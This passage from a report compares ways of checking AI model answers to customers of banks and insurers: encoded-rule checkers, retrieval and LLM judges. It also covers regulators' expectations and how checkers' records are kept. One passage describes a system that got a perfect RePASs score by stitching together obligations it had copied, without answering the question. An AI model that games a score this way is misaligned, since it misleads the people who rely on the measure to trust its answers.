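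There is little good evidence on how much work this upkeep takes. *Catala* (2021) reports that programmers and lawyers encoded about 15% of a notoriously difficult section of the US tax code in four two-hour sessions. At that rate, the whole section would take about 53 hours of joint work. This estimate covers writing the code, not maintaining it, and the work predates today's language models.

Firms can take "weeks or even months" to put a regulatory update fully into practice, an executive at the compliance software company AscentAI says in FinTech Global's *Why regulatory intelligence is moving to the centre of the enterprise*. The executive gives no data, and AscentAI sells a way to speed this up. A bank could measure its own delay by counting the days between a rule taking effect and the update to its rule set. During those days, the checker may approve outdated answers and block correct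 ones.

### Measuring completeness

A firm can start by tracing each clause of a regulation or contract to the encoded rules that implement it. *QUARE* (2026), a study of software requirements, divides the number of fully or partly satisfied clauses by the number that apply. Counting partial matches in full can overstate coverage. In Rhodes's study, one of the credit agent's obligations contains three duties, but its check tests only one. QUARE's formula would score that obligation at 100%, while counting duties would give 33%.

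Someone also has to decide which clauses contain requirements. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), six engineers labelled 398 clauses of the EU's data protection law and 574 of its AI Act. They then rated the completeness and other qualities of 1,091 requirements that software had derived from the laws. None of the engineers had formal legal training, so a bank that copied the method would want a lawyer to check the labels.

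ARc's links between rules and source statements do some of this tracing automatically. AWS also describes a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the document the rules represent. The California insurer could get a perfect score for its manual, and the checker would still approve the unlawful refusal. The firm needs a list of every applicable document before it can interpret the score.

Replaying past cases can reveal rules that nobody thought to list. An insurer could take complaints that customers won, run the original answers through the checker and see which ones pass. Regulators' enforcement cases can be used in the same way.

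A replay can point to missing rules and facts, as Bae's comparison with company records shows. After the encoding was improved, 11% of its results still disagreed with the records. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements, of which about 32% pointed to an omitted rule that a company must be independent of larger ones. Another 27% pointed to a missing fact, namely that the company had used up its grace period before the data began.

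The encoding also did much worse on companies in large business groups. Of 333 records from such companies, only 12 claimed small or medium-sized status, but the encoding gave that status to 136. It was wrong about 37% of these records, compared with 10% of the others. An insurer should likewise break its results down by state, product and type of customer, because an average can hide differences like this.

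Complaints miss the customers who never discover that an answer was wrong, so the firm also needs to review a random sample of the answers it released. If reviewers find no errors in 300 answers, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its released answers are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. Both figures assume that the reviewers miss nothing. Reviewers also have to work from the law and the contract, because if they rely on the rule set, they will miss the same errors as the checker.

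### Is a partial check worth having?

Supporters of encoded rules reply that they never meant to encode everything. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* aims to formalize the law that can be formalized and should be executable, and counts tax and financial regulation among the suitable areas. Chaudhri and colleagues hold that the legal text keeps its authority and the code only supports it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes using code for the rules that allow it and the ordinary text for provisions that need judgement.

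Some evidence suggests that a partial check saves work. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) tested a chatbot against encoded requirements from the EU's AI Act. The process took 18 hours, including 14 hours of human review, and reproduced every finding of a manual audit that had taken 72 hours. People still had to decide beforehand which of the Act's risk categories the chatbot belonged to. The test covered only one chatbot, and matching an audit can't reveal problems that the audit missed.

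An insurer could begin with the rules that its assistant breaks most often. Suppose that waiting periods, age limits and exclusions account for 60 of every 100 wrong answers, and that employees who read every draft catch half of all wrong answers. Without a check, 50 of the 100 reach customers. If the check stops those 60 and employees catch half of the other 40, 20 reach customers.

That benefit shrinks if employees stop reading answers marked "passed". All 40 remaining errors then reach customers, which is still fewer than the 50 that would reach them without the check. But if the check stopped only 40 errors and employees stopped reading the rest, 60 would reach customers, more than with no check at all. The insurer can reduce this risk by replacing "passed" with a more specific label, such as "benefit amount and waiting period checked, payment date not checked", so employees can see what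 they still have to read.

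## Is it enough to give the model the regulatory text?

A firm could give its AI assistant the regulations and contracts themselves instead of encoding them as rules. The assistant could then draw on every clause, including those nobody has turned into code. This makes answers much more accurate, but the assistant can still miss a clause, use an old version or misapply it. The closest comparison between this approach and encoded rules comes from a company that sells encoded rules.

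### How retrieval works

A short contract fits in a prompt, but including a whole rulebook would make every answer slow and expensive. Retrieval software therefore selects the passages that seem relevant. Suppose a British customer insures a one-day wedding six months away, and a week later asks the insurer's assistant whether she can cancel the policy for a refund.

1. Before any questions arrive, software splits the rulebook into short passages.
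2. The software searches for passages that resemble her question. A keyword search looks for the same words. A search by meaning compares lists of numbers that represent the question and each passage, so it can match "get my money back" with "right to cancel". Many systems combine the two.
3. A second model, called a reranker, reads her question alongside each passage and keeps the best few.
4. The language model receives those passages with the question and writes an answer that cites them.

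She has no right to cancel, because the FCA's exception for short-term policies applies to one-day events. The assistant can go wrong in several ways:

| What goes wrong | What the assistant tells her |
|---|---|
| The search returns the rule for life insurance | She has 30 days to cancel |
| The search finds the general rule but not the exception | She has 14 days |
| The search finds a version that wasn't in force when she bought the policy | A time limit that doesn't apply to her |
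| The search finds everything, but the model counts the six months before the wedding | She has 14 days |

Each of these answers could cite a genuine FCA rule, so a citation alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Legal research tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that retrieve legal text on 202 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, counting any answer that was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately. Legal publishers had advertised retrieval as a way to stop AI tools from inventing law, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" citations.

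The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucination. Some had more than one.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" using a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case as holding that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, when the court had held the opposite.

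The error rates are a poor guide to current products because the researchers chose hard questions and the tools are more than two years old. But all three causes of the errors still appear in newer studies.

### Financial rules in Abu Dhabi

Much of the research on financial regulation uses ObliQA, a set of 27,869 questions introduced in *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote the questions from 40 documents of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own rulebook. The centre's experts reviewed 991 of the questions and judged 87% of the linked passages relevant.

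The researchers also designed RePASs, a score that doesn't require a correct answer for comparison. It uses three numbers between 0 and 1. E measures how well the passages support the answer, C measures how strongly the answer contradicts them, and O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer includes.

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

*AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024) describes a system that copied the obligations out of the retrieved passages and joined them together. Its answers got a perfect score of 1, far above that of human experts, even though they could be incoherent and fail to address the question.

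The search step can also miss relevant passages. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) trained a search model on the Abu Dhabi rules, which raised the share of relevant passages in its top ten results from 25.6% to 77.4%. A plain keyword search found 67.8%. Even the trained model therefore missed almost a quarter of the relevant passages.

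They then compared two small models, which scored 0.668 and 0.673 with the retrieved passages and 0.657 and 0.662 without them, although the answers without passages misstated obligations and cited nothing. Vague answers contradict very little, so for one model, C fell from 0.189 to 0.081 without the passages, which made up for most of the fall in O from 0.301 to 0.169.

The models tested were small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, which keeps questions confidential, and larger models have more legal knowledge. But the result is a reason for anyone buying a retrieval product to ask how the same model scores without retrieval, since the rulebook may contribute little to a good score.

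### Missed exceptions and cross-references

An answer often depends on several provisions, and missing one can reverse it. Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, tested this on Korean rules for publicly funded research. These rules range from a statute down to a manual, so one answer may need a duty from the statute, a condition from a decree and a spending limit from a notice. Financial regulation has similar layers.

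The researchers used a language model to expand 56 real enquiries into 231 questions. They measured how often the top ten results contained every provision needed to answer a question. Their method, RefWalk, also follows the cross-references in the provisions it finds.

| What the question needs | Search by meaning | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|
| One provision | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Two provisions, or a condition | 48.1% | 59.3% |
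| Several documents or many provisions | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| A condition combined with, for example, several documents or a penalty | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| All questions | 38.5% | 45.9% |

Adding a reranker to the ordinary search raised its overall figure only to 39.0%. The search models were small, and larger ones may do better. Results also depend heavily on how the rules are structured. The methods found 90% to 100% of the provisions needed from US health privacy rules, which are much flatter.

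Citations were unreliable too. With ordinary retrieval, only 52.6% of the provisions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cited were correct. RefWalk raised this to 65.7%, partly by making the model list each claim under the rule that supports it instead of adding citations at the end.

Following cross-references is not enough. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) examined the compliance gaps that its retrieval system had missed. Of these, 29% involved three or more cross-references, but 35% involved obligations that the text only implied, and another 21% existed only under one country's version of the rules.

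### The version that was in force

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 312 questions whose answers depend on which version of German law applies. In one, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law will wrongly award the full loss.

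The table shows how often the models reached the right conclusion. The retrieval system took the date from the question and searched only the versions in force on that date.

| Model and type of question | No documents | Web search | Retrieval by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after training | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
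| Claude Opus 4.5, older law applies | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |

Retrieval by date helped every model in the table. When the researchers removed the date filter for some questions, accuracy fell substantially. Web search was less reliable, scoring 20 to 24 percentage points lower on questions about events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages.

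A model can also reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. With retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 83% of the time but got full marks for its reasoning only 50% of the time. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck. An insurer that reviews only its assistant's conclusions may overestimate how well the assistant applies the rules.

Choosing the date is a legal question. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version in force at the time of the events usually applies, but a newer version may apply to earlier events, for instance to better protect someone's rights. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) recommends storing both the period when a rule has legal effect and the date when the official system recorded it.

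Giving a model the wrong documents can be worse than giving it none. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents overturned a model's correct answers. It also cites a study in which a collection of only current texts returned the wrong version. An insurer that relied solely on the FCA's Handbook API would have the same problem.

### Mistakes with the full text in the prompt

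Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, removed retrieval errors by giving models the whole text. They work for or with Aethis, which sells software that runs encoded rules. One of their tests used an invented insurance policy for building projects. It covers damage done while reaching a defective part as follows:

- the damage is not covered;
- but it is covered if the project is worth at least £100 million;
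- unless the defect is in the design;
- but that limit doesn't apply if the project is worth at least £500 million.

In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 cases right. It wrongly refused a claim for a design defect on a project worth exactly £500 million, but accepted the same claim at £800 million. In April, it got all 74 cases right in an enlarged set. On 20 harder cases, it scored 19 or 20, depending on how much it reasoned, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18.

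Aethis's encoded rules scored 100% throughout, but that isn't evidence that they were correct, because the company wrote both the rules and the insurance cases, and no insurance professional checked the expected answers. The models' scores are more informative and suggest that a strong model with the full text seldom fails, even on nested exceptions. Newer models have since appeared.

A fairer test used 949 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks written by other people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts, and the encoded rules determined the answer. This method got 94.8% right, compared with 91.8% when the same model answered directly. Of the 29 extra correct answers, 21 came from two of the nine tasks, one on hearsay evidence and one on a clause in loan agreements.

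Some of that gain may come from tuning, because Aethis adjusted its instructions for these tasks, while the model on its own received the benchmark's standard prompts. The encoded rules also replaced the model's answers instead of checking them, so a bank can't infer from this result how many mistakes a checker would catch.

### VERAFI: rules as advice

VERAFI, a research system from AWS, uses both retrieval and encoded rules. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) tested it on questions like those in FinanceBench, which tests models on company filings. The filings came from American Water Works, AMD, American Express and Boeing.

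The software splits the filings into slightly overlapping pieces of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. A search by meaning finds 15 pieces, and a reranker keeps three. Claude Sonnet 4 then writes the answer using a calculator, Python and web search.

The final component is a set of more than 80 rules on accounting, US securities regulation and arithmetic, which AWS's autoformalization software wrote in logic and in plain English. One defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. An LLM judge graded the answers:

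| System | Factually correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 7.1% | 44.0% |
| Search by meaning | 33.3% | 53.6% |
| Search by meaning and reranking | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| The same, with tools and web search | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| The same, with rules | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The tools and web search accounted for 38 points of the improvement from 52.4% to 94.7%. Retrieval with reranking found only two thirds of the relevant material, and the web could supply much of the rest because these companies' filings are public. A bank's contract with a customer isn't on the web, so the bank shouldn't expect the same gain.

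The prompt with the rules scored 4.3 points higher than the one without them. Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't give the number of questions, but all their retrieval recall scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests there were 21. If so, 4.3 points is less than one question. The two prompts also differed in other instructions.

VERAFI also uses the rules only as guidance in the prompt. The model can ignore or misapply them, and its answer isn't checked against them afterwards. Suppose a company earns $10 million, and its assets grow from $90 million to $110 million over the year. VERAFI's rule divides earnings by average assets, which gives a return on assets of 10%. If the model divides by year-end assets instead, it gets 9.1%. Putting the rule in the prompt makes that error less likely, whereas a checker with the same rule would stop it. VERAFI's results are therefore weak evidence that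 rules help a model write answers, and no evidence about how well a checker catches wrong ones.

### How the two approaches compare

Retrieval alone doesn't test an answer, so the alternative to a checker is an LLM judge that reads the retrieved text. The table compares the two checks.

| | LLM judge with retrieved text | Checker with encoded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Invented rules, misleading wording and many wrong conclusions, but less reliably with close calculations and chains of exceptions | Wrong amounts, dates and limits, and missing conditions, if someone has encoded them |
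| Vague terms | Can judge them, though not always consistently | Needs a chosen reading, or a person or model to decide |
| Completeness | Every document in the collection, if the search finds the right passage | Only the encoded rules |
| Speed of updating | As soon as someone adds the new text and its dates | After someone has encoded and vetted the change |
| Set-up cost | Collecting documents and testing the search | The same documents, plus hours of expert vetting for each |
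| Cost per answer | About 2 cents for GPT-5.4 with the full text | Almost nothing for the solver, but more for translation and false blocks |
| Repeatability | Can change between runs and when the model changes | Same verdict for the same rules and translation |
| Audit trail | The passages and the model's explanation | The rule and the values behind the verdict |

The cost and speed figures from Simpson and colleagues overstate the advantage of encoded rules. Their software took less than a thousandth of a second per case, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for GPT-5.4, but their software received the facts as labelled values. ARc, which has to translate a conversation first, takes 5 to 15 seconds.

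Models can attempt to apply vague terms, but they do less well on them than on clear ones. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to detect breaches of financial rules. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed breaches and false alarms, was 96.3 for data security, where the rules are clear, and 82.1 for corruption, which requires judgement about intent.

The last row of the table matters in a dispute because a retrieval system can record which passages it gave the model but not whether the model followed them.

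### The case for retrieval

Retrieval doesn't require translating regulation into a form that machines can interpret, a step that *CTRAG* (2026) calls a major obstacle to automating compliance at scale. An insurer can add a new contract to its collection in minutes, without deciding in advance which clauses customers will ask about.

A model given the regulatory text can also find rules that nobody thought to encode. If the collection includes California's Insurance Code, the model may find the good driver rule that was missing from the car insurer's manual and flag the refusal as unlawful.

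Better models also improve the system without any work by the firm. The problem of GPT-5.4 missing construction claims disappeared within weeks, whereas an encoded rule with the wrong threshold stays wrong until someone notices it. As models get better at long documents, firms can also put more of the text in the prompt and depend less on the search.

### The case for encoded rules

Given the same rules and the same translation, the checker always reaches the same verdict and identifies the rule behind it. A firm can test a benefit limit just below, at and just above the threshold, and know that the rule will behave the same way tomorrow. A good test result for a model applies only to the version the firm tested.

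Models can change without notice, and not always for the better. Between March and April 2026, Simpson and colleagues ran the same 68 cases on an invented law about spacecraft crews. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61 correct answers to 67, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 before the researchers could repeat its test.

Better instructions don't reliably fix the model's errors. When told to consider each exemption separately, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 4 applicants instead of 7, but it also accepted 20 who didn't qualify. By contrast, an engineer who corrects an encoded rule can use a solver to find every case whose result changes.

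The advantage is smaller for ARc, whose translation models can change too, than for checks on an agent's tool calls, which need no translation.

For a bank or insurer, the choice between encoded rules and retrieval depends largely on the type of statement. Encoding is worth the effort for a fee or benefit that rarely changes and that thousands of customers ask about. Retrieval is better for unusual questions, new documents and explanations.

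### Using both

An insurer can use the two checks on different parts of an answer. Suppose its assistant writes, "You'll receive $800 for your stay. You can appeal if you disagree, and an appeal won't affect your premium." The checker tests the $800. An LLM judge looks for passages that support the statements about appeals and premiums, and an employee reviews any statement the judge finds no support for.

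The judge should run its own search. If it reads only the passages the assistant used, it can't detect an exception that the assistant's search missed.

Disagreements between the two checks are also useful, as they were with Hall and Eiers's covenant formulas. If the checker approves the Californian refusal but the judge cites the good driver rule, an employee can correct the answer and add the missing rule to the checker. If the judge approves a benefit that the checker rejects, either the judge misread the contract or someone encoded it wrongly.

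Retrieval can also help experts find the rules to encode, as it did in the Taiwanese study of penalties. Software can trace many of the links between provisions. *From Regulation to Requirements* reports that 99% to 100% of the cross-references its software extracted from two EU laws were genuine, but that the software missed 13% to 16% of the cross-references in the text, including some short ones such as "paragraphs 1 and 2". An expert would still have to read the text for the references it missed, since one of them could lead to an exception.

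*Policy-as-Prompt* describes a design between the two approaches. Software turns a firm's documents into a tree of rules linked to their sources, and then into prompts for a language model that monitors an AI agent. The system keeps an audit log and includes human review. This design makes decisions easier to trace than ordinary retrieval does, but they are less repeatable than a solver's because a model still makes them.

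### What a fair test would need

None of these studies compares a checker with an LLM judge on the same financial answers under equal conditions. An and colleagues came closest, but with unvetted rule sets and mostly artificial errors. A better test would give every method the same current model, documents and customer facts, and compare five versions of an assistant:

1. the model alone;
2. the model with retrieval;
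3. the model with retrieval and the encoded rules in its prompt, as in VERAFI;
4. the model with retrieval and an LLM judge;
5. the model with retrieval and a checker.

Comparing versions 3 and 5 would show whether enforcing the rules adds anything to telling the model about them. Version 1 would guard against the problem that Deußer and colleagues found.

The questions should come from real customers and involve old contracts, vague terms, long chains of exceptions and matters that the rules don't address. Lawyers who had no part in encoding the rules should decide the right answers, without seeing which method produced which reply. The researchers should judge the reasoning in each reply as well as its conclusion, and run each question several times.

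A comparison of the methods would also have to hold the rate of false blocks equal. If each method had its own questions, it would take about 2,300 released answers per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2% in those answers.

The researchers should also change some of the rules halfway through the test and count the hours experts spend on each method. Retrieval might need only the new text, while the checker would need new code and another round of vetting. The researchers could then measure how many wrong answers each method released before its update was complete.

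## Who is responsible for a checked answer, and what do regulators ask for?

A firm remains responsible for what its assistant tells customers, whichever check it uses. Suppose an insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that her hospital stay isn't covered, and a checker bought from a software company passes the answer. The customer can complain to the insurer, and the regulator will hold the insurer responsible. Depending on their contract, the insurer may be able to recover its losses from the software company, but this doesn't change what it owes the customer.

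The insurer's own liability insurance may not help either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found large gaps in what standard policies cover. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, although probably from a very low base, since ChatGPT was released only in late 2022.

Regulators largely agree about who is responsible. They are much less specific about how a firm should test its answers.

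### British regulators

On 24 November 2026, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that use or offer AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if another company supplied the AI. The firm should be able to show that it understands how autonomous the system is, which risks it creates, and which controls manage those risks in real time and under stress.

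A checker that holds back wrong answers is a real-time control, but a firm that has never measured how many wrong answers the checker lets through would struggle to show that it understands the risks.

The guidance also affects companies that sell AI to banks and insurers. A company may need FCA authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the question becomes pressing when an agent goes from giving information to moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. A company that only tests other firms' answers probably doesn't need authorisation, but one whose agent also pays claims may need it.

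The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and prefers to give firms flexibility rather than detailed rules, so it is unlikely to require any particular kind of check.

The FCA also works with the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October, the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on a consumer's behalf. Their letter to ministers of 16 November (DRCF, 2026) sets out what they expect of firms that sell such agents.

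*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), an earlier paper from the DRCF, states most plainly that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The FCA's November guidance is consistent with this and carries more weight, because the DRCF paper is expressly not a statement of policy.

According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the DRCF paper divides the practical work among three companies. The company that makes the model has a role in monitoring and emergency controls, the company that builds a system around it adapts those tools to the setting, and the firm that uses the system oversees it in operation. Sharing the work this way can make it hard to work out who caused a mistake, which is another reason for a firm to keep good records.

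Some firms want more detail than this. On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty, governance and operational resilience. LawFuel advises firms to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Rundle objects in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the FCA expects.

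The objection matters to a bank choosing a checker because the bank would want to know what rate of false approvals the FCA would tolerate, and the published accounts of the guidance give no figure. The FCA has been clearer that agents need limits, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. An encoded cap on payments would be a very clear limit.

### American bank examiners

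The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large US national banks, issued its first AI guidance for examiners on 4 November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no enforceable standards, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks typically comply closely with such guidance, Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, so they may assess themselves against it anyway.

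Under the framework, a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much agency it gives the system, and how closely people oversee the system. The sophistication of the technology matters less. The bank can then apply stricter controls to uses that could cause more harm.

Encoded rules could help a bank justify treating an AI agent as a lower risk. Suppose the agent can refund fees, and the rules cap each refund at $50 and each day's total at $5,000. If every refund passes through the checker, the agent can't refund more than $5,000 in a day, however badly it behaves. That limit gives the bank a reasonable argument, though the framework doesn't guarantee that the argument will be accepted.

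US banks tested their statistical models under 2011 guidance until the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026. According to American Banker, the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for models the guidance covers, the OCC (2026) won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. The OCC and two other federal regulators said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, federal model-risk guidance doesn't explain how to test a customer assistant, although consumer protection law still applies to what the assistant says.

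State regulators may matter more to smaller banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI.

### Insurance guidance and the EU AI Act

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin is a template that takes effect only in states that issue it, and more than 20 have. In it, regulators remind insurers that decisions made with AI have to meet the same legal standards as any others, so they can't be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory.

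EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors in August 2025. The opinion interprets existing insurance law for AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. These systems probably include most customer service assistants.

The model risk guideline from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, known as E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to the banks and insurers OSFI supervises and covers AI models they buy from other companies.

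The EU AI Act is binding law. From 2 December 2027, its duties for high-risk systems will apply to AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that only explains a policy or works out a hospital benefit should fall outside those duties.

| | Testing | Records | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin | Encourages methods for finding errors and bias | A written AI programme, and documents that regulators can request | Senior managers answer for the programme |
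| EIOPA opinion | In proportion to the risk | Data and modelling methods, so that others can trace and reproduce results | Throughout the system's life |
| Canada's E-23 | Independent review, then monitoring | An inventory of models, with documentation | Scrutiny in proportion to the model's risk |
| EU AI Act | Tests against measures chosen in advance | Automatic logs, which firms using the system generally keep for at least six months | Competent people who can override or stop the system |

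None of these four documents requires a formal check, rewards a firm for using one, or mentions encoded rules and solvers as a way to comply. The published accounts of the FCA's and OCC's guidance don't mention them either. A firm that relies on a checker therefore has to explain to its regulator why the method is suitable, as it would for any other control.

Formal checks could eventually help a firm comply with the AI Act. If a firm follows an official European standard, the law presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers, and a future standard could include checks against encoded rules. But the Act also calls for tests that use thresholds expressed as probabilities, and a proof that one answer follows from a rule set doesn't provide an error rate. The firm would still need to test a sample of real answers.

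### What a checker's record contains

Testing is only one of the duties in the table, and a checker may help more with record-keeping. Take the customer in the earlier hospital example, who went into hospital with pneumonia on day 20 of her policy. A useful record of that check would contain:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Messages | Her question and the draft answer, "You'll receive $800" |
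| Facts and their sources | Age and policy day from the insurer's records; illness and number of nights from the customer |
| Translation | Age 78, policy day 20, sickness, four nights, benefit of $800; all three models agreed |
| Untested text | None |
| Verdict | Invalid |
| Rules applied | Rule 3 (waiting period) and rule 7 (no benefit) |
| Versions | The rule set, solver, translation models and assistant |
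| Outcome | Draft held back; corrected answer of $0 sent at 14:32 |

ARc supplies some of this, including the verdict and the rules behind it, but the insurer has to save it and add the rest.

The version numbers matter if she complains two years later. By then the insurer may have rewritten rule 3, and the models that translated her message may no longer exist. An auditor can still compare the saved translation with her message and rerun the solver on the old rule set. Nobody can repeat an LLM judge's assessment once its maker has withdrawn the model.

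The record also makes the refusal easier to dispute. The DRCF paper warns that people may find it hard to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund. If the insurer tells this customer which facts and rules it used, she can reply that she fell ill on day 32, or that the waiting period doesn't apply to a policy she renewed.

According to the DRCF paper, UK data protection rules require traceable logs. They also require firms to use only the personal data they need, and the two duties can conflict. Her record contains health information. The insurer could delete her message and keep only the few values in the translation, but then an auditor couldn't tell whether the models had translated the message correctly. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the full message until the deadline for complaints has passed and then delete it.

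Customers may soon have their own agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to establish when they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and what consents are in place. A checker can log this information with each payment, provided the consent comes from a system the agent can't alter, as Rhodes proposed.

The record is much less useful for the decisions the AI Act classes as high-risk. Suppose a lender's statistical model gives an applicant a score of 540, and the lender requires 600. The checker can show that the refusal letter reported both numbers correctly, but not that 540 was an accurate or fair assessment of the applicant, which is the main concern when a model scores people.

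### What the record can't show

A complete log can still record unlawful decisions as valid. If a checker contained only the Californian car insurer's manual, without the state's good driver rule, it would log unlawful refusals as Valid, with the time, the facts and the rule applied. An auditor who read only those logs would see that the insurer had always followed its manual and would have no sign that it had broken the law.

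The logs prove that the answer followed from the code, but not that the code matches the law. For that, the insurer needs a separate file on each rule, showing which passage of the law the rule implements, which other readings the experts considered, which lawyer approved the choice, and how the code was tested. The file should also record when someone last compared the rule with the current law.

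This file could also protect senior managers. In the UK, the FCA can take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A manager who can produce a lawyer's reasoned approval and a set of tests is in a much better position than one with only Valid verdicts, however many there are.

If a court later rejects the insurer's reading of a rule, the insurer can use its logs to find the affected customers, but those logs may also be the best evidence for the regulator and the customers' lawyers.

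### Does official code bind?

An insurer would have less to justify if the regulator wrote the code, but even official code can conflict with the text of the law.

In the earlier car insurance example, the customer's last day to cancel was 17 or 18 March, depending on how the days are counted. Suppose the FCA published code that gave 17 March. The customer cancels on 18 March, the insurer follows the FCA's code and refuses, and a court later decides that she was in time.

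If the code were FCA guidance, the insurer would probably escape a fine but would still have to let her cancel. The FCA generally doesn't discipline firms for conduct that was in line with its guidance at the time. But according to the FCA's Handbook, guidance represents the regulator's view, doesn't bind the courts and can't affect the rights of a firm's customers.

Lawmakers could instead make the code binding. Insurers would know exactly what the law required, but a programming mistake would be law until someone amended it. Customers would also have to read code, or trust someone else's account of it, to know their rights. *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), by Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, argues against giving code the status of legislation and recommends treating it as an interpretation that people can challenge. Chaudhri and colleagues also treat the text as authoritative.

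In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring issuers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, to file a Python program showing how the money would flow to investors. It left the requirement out of its final rules in 2014.

Regulators could get some of the benefits without publishing a whole program. They could publish test cases with official answers, such as one in which a customer receives the terms on 4 March and cancels on 18 March. Britain's tax authority already tests commercial payroll software and lists the products that pass. Test cases can't settle every question, but lawyers can read them and regulators wouldn't have to maintain software.

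### When many firms buy the same rules

Until regulators do this, many firms will probably buy rules from a vendor. A vendor can afford more lawyers and testing than a small insurer can, but a mistake in its rules affects every customer at once.

Suppose 20 insurers need the same rule, any encoding of it has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and insurers that write their own code make mistakes independently.

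| | Each insurer writes its own | All buy one vendor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of insurers with the mistake | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one has it | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 have it | Practically zero | 1% |

An insurer faces the same risk of error whether it writes its own rules or uses a vendor's, and less if the vendor does the work better. The regulator has more to worry about when many insurers share a vendor, because even a rare mistake could affect the whole market. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. When insurers write their own rules, a customer who gets different answers from two companies may expose an error, but if 20 companies give the same wrong answer, it looks like an industry standard.

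The independence assumption can understate the risk of insurers writing their own code. If they all use the same language model to translate the rule, many of them may make the same mistake even without sharing a vendor.

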